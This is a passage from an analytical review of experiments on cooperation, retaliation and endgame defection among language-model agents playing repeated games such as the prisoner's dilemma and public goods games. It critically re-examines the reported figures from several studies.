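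The repetition and reputation scores come from 15 rounds, but they don't show whether cooperation rose or fell. Early rounds count for more because later ones are less likely to happen in the game the prompt describes. A pair that cooperated only in the first five rounds would score 70 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pair that cooperated only in the last ten. The 77 percent score for repetition in the prisoner's dilemma is about what a pair would get by defecting in round 1 and then always cooperating, but a pair with occasional lapses throughout could get the same score.

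The paper reports that under reputation, the models other than Gemini defected in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Under repetition, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also had high first-round defection rates in these two games, where repetition helped least. Defecting in the first round lowers the score directly and gives the other players a defection to respond to.

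#### Why changing partners weakens repetition

Two players who keep meeting can punish each other directly. If partners change every round, the punishment has to come from a stranger who wasn't harmed and may lose points by punishing. That stranger also has to read the record correctly. Defecting against a known free rider enforces cooperation, but in a short record it looks just like free riding. Tewolde and colleagues add that a few defectors can undermine cooperation for everyone once all players mix.

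With reputation information, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. Scores were lower with the fuller record in all four games, most of all in the trust game, although in theory it should help agents tell punishment from free riding.

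Cooperation in repeated games rose sharply in a simulation where models that earned more became more common. The average score went from 59 to 99 percent over 1,000 steps. It rose because the mix of models changed, not because any agent cooperated more as a game went on.

### Rivalry between teams

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a theory that people evolved to cooperate through repeated interaction and competition between groups acting together. In each tournament, six copies of one small model formed two teams of three and played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model played five tournaments in each of three conditions. In the first, every agent played every other agent for individual points. In the second, agents played only members of the other team, for team points. In the combined condition, every agent played every other agent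 for both individual and team points.

| Model | Individual: first round / overall | Rivalry: first round / overall | Combined: first round / overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 27% / 22% | 26% / 23% | 39% / 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 29% / 21% | 29% / 13% | 43% / 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 61% / 50% | 71% / 59% | 65% / 55% |

The combined condition had the highest cooperation rates for Qwen3 and Phi-4, but not for Cogito, which also answered questions about the game least accurately. But cooperation did not build up over the rounds in the combined condition. The overall rate never exceeded the first-round rate for any model in any condition, and Phi-4's cooperation often drifted down during play.

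It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from rivalry, because the stated goal changed along with the opponents. With the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates who cooperate earn their team 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that wants team points should always cooperate with a teammate, so the dilemma largely disappears. This could explain even the higher first-round rates, even though the prompt hid the opponent's identity in that round, because two of an agent's five opponents were teammates in the combined condition and none were in the rivalry condition.

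### Messages before play

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let agents send a single word before each round of a stag hunt. Each of four players earns 10 points if all of them hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare, hare hunters get 3 points and stag hunters get nothing. Groups of four different models never managed to cooperate without messages, but their reported cooperation rate with messages was 48.3 percent.

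The true rate for the mixed groups was probably about twice as high. For groups made up of two pairs of related models, the paper gives the rate with messages as 50 percent in one place and 100 percent in another. The 100 percent figure must be correct, because these groups earned exactly 30 points per player over three rounds, which is possible only if everybody hunted the stag every time. If the mixed groups' rate was also halved, the true figure was about 97 percent. Since the paired groups cooperated fully from the first round, messages produced a high start and not a buildup.

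Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, however, because a player who expects the others to hunt the stag earns most by joining them. The players only need to know what the others will do. In cooperative rounds, "stag" was the word in 73 percent of messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, as Tewolde and colleagues note, defection remains the better choice even when players make non-binding promises.

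Messages still seemed to help in a four-player public goods game with punishment, where contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent of the endowment. Madmoun and Lahlou report that average payoffs nevertheless fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, which they attribute to exploitation and punishment. But the games with messages may have ended after six rounds instead of the planned ten. With a multiplier of 4, groups with messages contributed everything and earned 480 tokens each, which is what full contribution pays over six rounds. If all games with messages were that short, payoffs with the original multiplier rose from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens a round. The multiplier of 4 removes the dilemma, since players get back a full token for each one they contribute.

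### Projects that pay nothing at first

Some projects have to reach a certain size before they bring any return, so early contributors can lose everything they put in if the others stop. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* models this as a game with a construction phase in which contributions bring no return. Groups of Llama3-8B agents got past this phase, while groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents began to free ride and got stuck in it. The study attributes the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

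Messages helped most when agents promised specific amounts, which the others could check afterwards, while vague slogans did little. Outside incentives could fail while the project was being built. Groups that mixed different agents were more likely to escape the deadlock. If cooperation increases after the project starts producing returns, that doesn't necessarily mean trust has grown, because contributing now brings a return that it didn't before.

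### A trained default or trust gained during the game?

Several of these effects appear in the first round, before an agent has learned anything about its partners. Training may make some models inclined to give, and a group of such models would look as if its members trusted each other. The final game in Hu and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since which model an agent ran on predicted contributions better than ten rounds of experience did. Teo's finding that Qwen 2.5 agents, unlike people, did not reduce their contributions over the rounds also fits.

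Any default level of cooperation depends heavily on the game's rules and the prompt's wording, so a fixed default can't be the whole explanation. In *CoopEval*, largely the same models that defected in single games cooperated much more when the games repeated. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that models in a repeated public goods game changed how much they cooperated when told in the prompt that they were playing against themselves instead of another AI agent. But neither result requires agents to build trust during play, because an agent can read in its opening prompt that the game will continue and decide to cooperate from the start.

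Experience can affect later play when agents receive it as text. Madmoun and Lahlou had Claude Opus 4.1 write lessons from earlier, shorter games and put them into the prompts for the ten-round public goods game. Agents with these lessons earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 251.1 for agents that had played the same earlier games but received only neutral advice. Agents carried over pessimism from the earlier games in 62 percent of the reasoning samples with the real lessons, compared with fewer than 5 percent of those with neutral advice. The lessons made cooperation seem futile, so this is evidence of lost trust. An equally direct test of gained trust would give agents in the same round of the same game either their real history of cooperation or an edited one in which the others had defected. Agents that cooperate by default would contribute about the same in both cases.

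Researchers could test how long a buildup lasts by withdrawing fixed cooperators halfway through a game while leaving the history in the prompt. Suppose two fixed cooperators have brought a group to 66 percent. Once they no longer count toward the average, agents that follow the response rule with a = 0 and b = 0.9 would give a tenth less each round. Agents with a strong default would return to their model's usual level, and agents that had come to trust each other would stay near 66 percent.

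## Why does cooperation decline gradually in some groups?

If each member of a group gives a tenth less than they last saw others give, cooperation declines without anyone deciding to stop cooperating. This imperfect matching explains most of the decline in human groups, and it may occur among language model agents too. But experiments with these agents have mostly examined two other possible causes: how much of the past the agents can see, and whether they reason in writing before they choose. Either could lower cooperation in a game with no known last round.

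### Longer histories

Liu and colleagues had seven open models play four games against copies of themselves: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The agents could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination of model, game and history length three times. In the prompt, they told the agents that each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another and asked them to maximize their total long-run payoff. The agents had to write out their reasoning before each move.

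A game that really continued with that probability would last 100 rounds on average. Liu and colleagues set a maximum of 500, and their count of 378,000 reasoning traces equals 756 runs times 500 rounds, so nearly all runs seem to have reached the maximum. The continuation probability is well above the theoretical threshold for sustaining cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma, which is again one half.

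Even so, cooperation was lower with a long history than with a short one in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues call this the memory curse. Its size varies enormously:

| Model | Game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Trust game | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Traveler's dilemma | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
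| Gemma-3-12B | Public goods | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Trust game | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Public goods | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

All rows except the last count as "Memory Cursed", including Mistral's drop of 3 points. The comparison has to start at about two rounds of history, because agents that could see no earlier rounds usually cooperated very little. Tewolde and colleagues found that varying the history length from 2 to 4 made no difference to cooperation between fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits Liu and colleagues' results fairly well, since most of their models also cooperated at a steady rate in that game over that range.

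### Whether cooperation falls during a run

Liu and colleagues report averages over whole runs, not round-by-round curves, but some of the loss must happen during play. In round 3, an agent that can see two rounds and an agent that can see 80 have the same amount of history, and their prompts differ only in the stated limit on how far back they can look. The two conditions should therefore start alike. For GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, most of the 71-point gap must develop later, but this alone doesn't show whether cooperation fell with the long history or rose with the short one.

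In their appendix, Liu and colleagues report earnings both as a plain average and as a weighted average in which each round counts 1 percent less than the one before. The weighting gives the first 100 of 500 rounds 64 percent of the weight instead of 20 percent, so the weighted average should be higher if earnings fell during the game. For GPT-OSS-20B with 80 visible rounds, it is 134.5 points, compared with a plain average of 113.8. If earnings were constant within the first 100 rounds and within the remaining 400, these averages imply about 152 points a round in the first stretch and 104 in the second. Mutual defection gives 100 points a round, so cooperation had almost disappeared in those later rounds. When agents see no history and so have nothing to respond to, the two averages are nearly equal (121.8 and 121.4).

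This is decent evidence that cooperation declined within runs, but it can't show how gradually. Each of the three runs may have collapsed suddenly at a different time, just as o1-mini's agents seem to have stopped contributing one after another. The runs also differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 28 points in the weighted average.

The same check gives different results for other combinations. Mistral's earnings in the trust game barely changed over the run (8.04 weighted, 7.96 plain). Gemma's earnings in the traveler's dilemma with ten visible rounds seem to have risen (3.02 weighted, 3.87 plain). Both combinations are labeled "Memory Cursed". The label therefore covers a decline, little change and probably even an increase, and only the decline is unraveling.

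### From one defection to a lasting decline

Liu and colleagues propose that the decline starts when an agent that usually cooperates defects by chance, which happens occasionally because the models pick their words with some randomness. The agent's partner then retaliates. If agents can see only the last two rounds, both defections soon drop out of the prompt, and either agent may try cooperating again. If they can see the last 80, the defections stay in the prompt for 80 rounds, and any further retaliation adds to them. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, so a record full of defections makes another more likely.

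Even when mistakes are rare, a partner who can see more rounds is much more likely to see one. If an agent defects by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, a partner who can see two rounds will see at least one of these defections about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for a partner who can see 80 rounds.

But exposure to old defections isn't enough to cause a memory curse. Suppose agents follow the simple response rule with a = 0 and b = 0.9, but respond to the average of all the rounds they can see. A group with two visible rounds would then lose about 7 percent of its contributions per round, and a group with 80 visible rounds only about 0.3 percent, because the high early contributions keep the average up. Longer memory would protect cooperation in this case. For it to reduce cooperation, agents have to respond to old defections much more strongly than their share of the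 record justifies, for example by refusing to cooperate while any defection is visible.

Some of the written reasoning fits this. In the trust game, a Gemma agent that could see two rounds resumed cooperating to break up a series of defections. In another run, with 80 rounds visible, a Gemma agent in round 256 kept defecting, reasoning that its partner always did. However, the agents' language did not become more suspicious. GPT-OSS-20B used slightly fewer words about risk and betrayal with 80 visible rounds than with two, while its use of words about cooperation fell by 57 percent.

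Pairs with unequal memories provide better evidence. When one agent in the trust game could see two rounds and its partner could see 80, the partner cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Both agents had played the same rounds, so the gap must come from how many of those rounds each could see.

The public goods results are less consistent. Groups of Llama-4-Scout agents cooperated about 83 percent of the time when everyone could see two rounds and 90 percent when two of the three members could see 80. GPT-OSS-20B groups in which everyone could see 80 rounds cooperated 5.2 percent of the time in the paper's main results and 21.2 percent in this comparison. Three runs per condition are evidently too few to estimate some of these rates precisely.

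### Tests of the explanation

If bad records cause the problem, replacing them should help. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by keeping the history at 80 rounds but replacing all except the last two with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table compares this with the ordinary results for both history lengths:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
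|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2% | 45% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 51% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 38% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% |

Prompt length can't be what lowers cooperation, since the last column has as many rounds as the first. Hiding the old rounds, as in the middle column, recovers only part of the lost cooperation, while replacing them with invented cooperative rounds raises it well beyond that for three of the models. Liu and colleagues don't emphasize this difference, but it shows that a long history of cooperation supports further cooperation, just as a long history of defection discourages it. So memory seems to amplify whatever happened early on, which would also explain why runs with long histories differ so much from each other.

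The experiment doesn't show that a stray defection started the decline. Testing that would require inserting a single defection into an otherwise cooperative game and observing what follows.

It's also unclear whether the "Memory Immune" models can keep cooperating despite a history of defection. Liu and colleagues think so, partly because some of these models mention defection in up to 90 percent of their reasoning. But Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100.0 percent of its choices in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds, so it saw hardly any real defections, and its remarks must have been mostly about hypothetical ones. In another test, the invented rounds mixed cooperation and defection in the same proportions as the original play. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated fully, but if the proportions came from its own games, its invented history would have contained almost no defections either.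 In the trust game, where Llama's agents did defect, its cooperation collapsed as the other models' did.

#### Training on forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues also noticed that models in the immune combinations wrote more about the future. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 public goods reasoning samples chosen for stressing long-term consequences. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to almost 100 percent in the public goods game. It also rose from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma, although neither game was in this training data.

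Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects against the memory curse. But 98 percent of the selected samples ended in cooperation, so a model trained on them learns to cooperate even though the samples were chosen for their style of reasoning and not their final move. The training also raised cooperation when histories were short, from 38 to 92 percent in the trust game with two visible rounds. Models that nearly always cooperate have few defections to react to, however they reason about the future. Training a second copy of Mistral on samples that end in cooperation but don't discuss the long term would show how much the style of reasoning matters.

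#### Removing the written reasoning

In the third test, agents gave only their move, without written reasoning. For each model, Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. For example, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in the trust game 100 percent of the time without written reasoning and 6.9 percent with it, again with 80 visible rounds.

The average effect across all 28 combinations was smaller. Extending the history from two rounds to 80 lowered cooperation from 77 to 50 percent with written reasoning and from 75 to 60 percent without it. Cooperation therefore fell even without reasoning, though the drop was almost twice as large with it. Reasoning sometimes increased cooperation, as in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, where Gemma cooperated 53 percent of the time with written reasoning and never without it.

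Many of the remaining drops occurred in the two GPT-OSS models. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell from 97 to 25 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. But these models are built to reason before they answer, so an instruction to output only a move may have hidden their reasoning without stopping it.

### Cutting the history during a game

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a partner's old defections partway through a game didn't help agents cooperate. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, played 20 rounds against a scripted partner that always defected. After 14 rounds, the experimenters deleted the partner's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it alone. Half of the agents never received any history, so these changes could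 not affect them.

Cooperation averaged 25.6 percent before the cut and 20.1 percent after it. It fell by 5.4 points in the games that Monoli and colleagues left untouched, 5.1 points where they deleted the defections, 4.4 points where they shortened the history, and 7.0 points where agents received no history. They describe the decline as a paradox in which erasing evidence of defection deepens the collapse, but among agents that received a history, cooperation fell most in the untouched games.

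Most of that fall seems to come from the first round, which raises the average for the rounds before the cut. Agents with a history nearly all cooperated in that round, before they knew anything about their partner, but their cooperation rate dropped to about 4 percent in the next round and stayed low. Excluding the first round, they cooperated about 10 percent of the time before the cut and 9 percent after. Agents without a history cooperated between 25 and 42 percent of the time throughout.

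Monoli and colleagues also asked some agents to write reflections, which stayed in the prompt after the cut. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among these agents and by 2.7 among the others. They suggest that agents persuade themselves with their own earlier arguments. This may well happen, since text about defection can influence an agent even if the agent wrote it. However, the gap between the two groups was 5 points even in games where the history was left intact, so it doesn't measure how well agents recover from losing their memories.

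The two studies don't really conflict. Liu and colleagues gave agents invented evidence of cooperation and paired each one with another agent that could cooperate in response. Monoli and colleagues mostly removed evidence, and their agents' partner defected again in the next round. Going back to cooperation against such a partner would be a mistake. Monoli and colleagues agree that retaliation depends on the text in the prompt, and their agents' behavior stayed steady without a history, which supports this. Their experiment can't test whether two agents caught in mutual defection would return to cooperation if both lost their records at once.

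### Reasoning before each choice

In the memory experiment, agents had a history to reason about in writing. Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that written reasoning can also lower cooperation when there is no history. Two of their three experiments consist of single games, which can show how reasoning affects the level of cooperation but not how cooperation changes over rounds.

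In one experiment, GPT-4o played a four-player public goods game in which each player either kept 100 points or put them into a pot that was doubled and split equally. A player who contributed got back 50 points from their own 100. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 percent when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop appeared by five or six steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 58 percent.

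Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models, or modes of the same model, with and without built-in reasoning. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 single games:

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
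| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 100 / 0 | 64 / 0 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but hardly at all in Claude. The Claude and Qwen pairs are the cleanest comparisons because only the thinking mode changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by 4 points in Claude and by 100 in Qwen, so the effect of extra reasoning evidently depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3 defected nearly every time even without extra reasoning.

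Newer models seem to defect in single games with or without reasoning. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning switched on and off, and so did a later version of Qwen3-30B, which has no built-in reasoning mode. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. These results challenge the idea that switching reasoning off restores cooperation, but the evidence is limited. Every model except the non-reasoning Gemini, including Qwen, was asked to reason step by step before choosing, so only one configuration answered without reasoning. The instruction to maximize points may also have affected the results, since Li and Shirado gave no goal and described preferable strategies, trust and future interaction as uncertain.

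#### What happened over ten rounds

In their third experiment, Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play the public goods game for ten rounds, with 100 runs for each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. The agents weren't told in advance that the game would repeat or how long it would last, so knowing which round was the last can't explain the results.

Cooperation did not decline in groups of four o1 agents, which cooperated about 20 percent of the time throughout. Groups of four GPT-4o agents stayed close to full cooperation. The GPT-4o groups had combined earnings of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for the o1 groups. These totals imply cooperation rates of about 98 and 19 percent, if they exclude the points that players started each round with. The paper's remark that cooperation "steadily declines" as more reasoning models join refers to differences between groups, not to a change over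 the rounds.

Cooperation declined over the rounds only in groups that mixed GPT-4o and o1 agents. The GPT-4o agents started with a cooperation rate of about 95 percent, which fell as the game went on, and fell faster in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents became somewhat more cooperative, but not enough to offset this decline. With two agents of each kind, the group's cooperation rate fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent.

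Hu and colleagues found the reverse when they added members who always cooperate. GPT-4o agents that respond to the others' contributions keep contributions high among themselves, but give less and less when some members contribute little. Explicit reasoning is therefore only an indirect cause of the gradual decline here. It makes o1 start low, and the agents around it then reduce their contributions over time. A few members that rarely contribute for any other reason should have much the same effect.

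Cooperation can also fail because agents don't think far enough ahead. In the early GovSim experiments by Piatti and colleagues (2024), few models could preserve a shared resource such as a fishery, mostly because they failed to consider the long-term effects of what they took, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). Later models do better, but not reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested groups running on eight newer models in a version of the fishery. With ample fish and no laws made by the agents, groups lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 percent of runs, and did so without any agent starving in 52.5 percent.

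## What do agents do when they know the game is about to end?

Agents can deliberately save defection for the last round only if they know which round is last. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting in that round earns more whatever the partner does, and the partner can no longer retaliate. Defecting earlier makes sense only after further backward induction or in response to something the partner has done. Cooperation can also decline gradually, even if no agent knows when the game will end.

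People tend to cooperate for a while and stop shortly before the end. According to Affonso, they typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of prisoner's dilemmas of known length. They also stop earlier as they play more games. Jung and colleagues take this pattern from experiments by Selten and Stoecker (1986) and Embrey and colleagues (2018). They also cite Mao and colleagues (2017), who found that cooperation can survive if some people keep cooperating even after a partner defects.

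### The same game with and without a known end

The cleanest test on language models changes only the information in the prompt about when the game ends. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B play ten rounds against themselves and each other, for 15 pairings in total. They told the agents in one version that the game would last at least ten rounds, and in the other that it would last exactly ten.

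When told the game would last "at least ten" rounds, every agent cooperated in every round. When told it would last "exactly ten", GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played and never earlier, while the other four models cooperated throughout. GPT-5 must therefore have defected because it knew which round was last. That the other models didn't defect is just as informative, because after nine rounds of mutual cooperation they had nothing to retaliate against. However, Pal and colleagues tested only 15 pairings, using settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic.

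GPT-5 took only the first step of backward induction. When it played against a copy of itself, both sides cooperated in round 9 and defected in round 10, the last round. An agent that expected the other to defect in round 10 would have had no reason to cooperate in round 9.

Newer models also differ in how they play the last round. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. Among Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, behavior in the last round ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, treated the last round much like the earlier ones. De Melo and colleagues call the newer group reasoning models, but note that the two groups also differ in size, training data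 and safety tuning, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

Model size alone also doesn't explain which agents stop cooperating at the end. The Qwen 2.5 models that Teo tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, ignored an announced last round, while the much larger Qwen3-235B nearly always stopped paying in the last round of the game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). But Llama-3.3-70B and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro both cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

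Cooperation can also start to drop slightly before the last round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each pick a number. As an agent raises its number x, its profit changes at a rate of 15 − 2x − y, where y is the other agent's number. The two earn the most together if both pick 3.75. One agent raised its number to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the final round, which is the number that maximizes its own profit if the other picks 4.5. The paper concludes that altruism fades continuously as the end approaches, but two increases by one agent are weak evidence of a continuous decline.

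#### When the end is only likely

A known last round is the extreme case of a short horizon. Pal and colleagues also told the models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of ending after each round. They asked each model for its move after every possible outcome of the previous round, rather than having the models play the games out. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B answered almost the same way at every probability. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after it had exploited its partner or both had defected.

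Ignoring these probabilities isn't necessarily a mistake. With the payoffs used here, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half, as it is in all four cases.

When the game has a 75 percent chance of ending, the same calculation no longer supports cooperation. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often agents in such games mentioned the horizon in their stated reasons. Agents running on Google's Gemini did so in 146 of 148 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for agents running on an OpenAI model, though ten cases are too few for a reliable rate. An agent may also mention the horizon without acting on it. In one of the ten cases, the agent noted the 75 percent chance but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case the game went on.

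### Three ways to finish a ten-round game

The largest set of endgame results comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the total number of rounds, the current round number and the full history, and used neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect".

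Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against themselves, each other and scripted partners, with five matches for each combination. The other nine were frontier models, which are more expensive to run. They played only against scripted partners, with one match for each combination of game and partner. Affonso then pooled all the cooperation games and partners to get each model's cooperation rate in every round:

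| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Share of round 9 cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 68.9% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 69.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
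| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% | Too little to measure |

The last column follows from the two before it. Affonso instead sorts models by fixed cutoffs for how often they cooperate. A terminal cooperator, such as Opus 4.6, cooperates more than half the time in round 10. A strategic exploiter, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperates more than half the time in round 9 and less than 10 percent of the time in round 10. An unconditional defector, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperates less than 20 percent of the time throughout.

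These cutoffs conflate how much a model cooperates with how it responds to the end of the game. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost all their remaining cooperation in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did, but they don't count as strategic exploiters because their cooperation rates were below 50 percent in round 9. Sonnet 4.5 lost almost half of its cooperation and fits no type. In Affonso's curves, GPT-4o Mini's cooperation declines gradually and DeepSeek R1's stays flat, so neither shows an endgame pattern.

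Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 of its matches, while Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72. This difference is too large to be chance, even with one match per combination. GPT-5 Nano also clearly cooperated rarely in the last round, but neither its partners nor the approaching end can explain this, because it already defected in nearly every first round.

#### Why cooperate for nine rounds and then defect?

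Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, in which selfish players cooperate early to protect a reputation. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose a selfish player and its partner have cooperated for the first eight of ten rounds. With probability q, the partner uses permanent retaliation and so never defects first. Otherwise, the partner is also selfish and plans to cooperate in round 9 and defect in round 10.

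If the first player cooperates in round 9 and defects in round 10, it gets 3 points and then either 5 or 1, depending on the partner:

3 + 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 4 + 4q.

If a selfish player defects in round 9, it gets 5 points. Either kind of partner then defects in round 10, adding 1 point for a total of 6. Waiting until round 10 to defect is at least as good if 4 + 4q ≥ 6, which means q must be at least one half. Defecting before round 9 is worse because it gives up more rounds of mutual cooperation. Two selfish players who each think the other is at least 50% likely to be a retaliator will therefore cooperate for nine rounds and both defect in the tenth.

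Kreps and colleagues showed that cooperation can last through most of a long game even if there is only a small chance that a player is a retaliator. Selfish players have a reason to imitate retaliators, because defecting would reveal that they are selfish. When that chance is small, though, cooperation starts to break down before the last round.

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate was the same in rounds 8 and 9, so its trajectory looks like the case with a high q. But a simpler rule, responding in kind until the last round and then defecting, would produce the same trajectory without requiring any beliefs about what kind of partner one has. Affonso found that Gemini's reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. This shows that the model treated the last round differently, but an agent following the simpler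 rule could easily use the same words.

Telling the agent that its partner is certain to defect in round 10 would help separate the two explanations. An agent that cooperates only to protect its reputation should then defect in round 9, because its reputation can no longer affect what its partner does. An agent following the simpler rule would still wait until round 10 to defect.

#### Do the Claude models value cooperation for itself?

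Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds, where it had nothing to gain by cooperating. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a terminal value for the model, pursued for its own sake, but adds that the Claude models may simply not apply backward induction to these choices. At first sight, the end of the game seems to override such a value in many matches, since cooperation fell from 100 to 57 percent.

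The timing of the fall contradicts this. About two thirds of it, 29 of 43 percentage points, came between rounds 1 and 2, and cooperation did not fall between rounds 9 and 10. Opus 4.6 therefore shows no endgame drop.

Retaliation explains the early fall much better. Affonso used 13 scripted partners in the prisoner's dilemma, of which at least three open by defecting and another chooses at random. If the rest open by cooperating, an agent that cooperates first and then copies its partner would cooperate in about 73 percent of second rounds. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71 percent of second rounds across all the cooperation games. Affonso's counts also imply that it defected about 205 times from round 2 onward, about 171 of them directly after its partner defected.

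The other 34 could include some deliberate defections near the end. Opus 4.6's cooperation also fell by 24 points between rounds 5 and 9, but the pooled rates don't show whether the model was anticipating the end or its partners were defecting more. Some of the scripts could have caused the drop, including one that punishes defections with longer and longer series of its own.

One result, broken down by partner, supports the retaliation explanation. Affonso reports that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, the frontier Claude models cooperated 100 percent of the time with a partner that always cooperates, and far less with one that always defects. With no defection to retaliate against, the models cooperated even in the last round, when defecting would have earned them 2 extra points. However, this result comes from a single match per model, and Sonnet 4.5's large drop in the pooled results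 must come from other partners or games. Last-round rates for every partner would settle whether the retaliation explanation is right.

The mix of partners also makes the comparison with people misleading. A person in round 10 often faces someone who has already stopped cooperating because the end is near, but none of the scripted partners does this. The gap between the agents' 57 percent and the human 10 to 20 percent therefore reflects the different partners they faced as well as differences between agents and people.

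If the Claude models don't change their behavior as the game ends, that doesn't show that they value cooperation for itself. The frontier Claude models referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but an agent that had never considered defecting might write the same thing. Results from single games, which are much like a last round because no future cooperation depends on them, suggest that the stated goal matters a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's single games, which didn't instruct agents to maximize points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in those of Tewolde and colleagues, which did give that instruction.

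Pal and colleagues found the same thing within one experiment. Their basic prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points. When they added one sentence asking the model to maximize its own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting nearly all the time. Any preference these models have for cooperation is too weak to override a plain request to earn points. Neither study tested Opus 4.6, which may behave differently.

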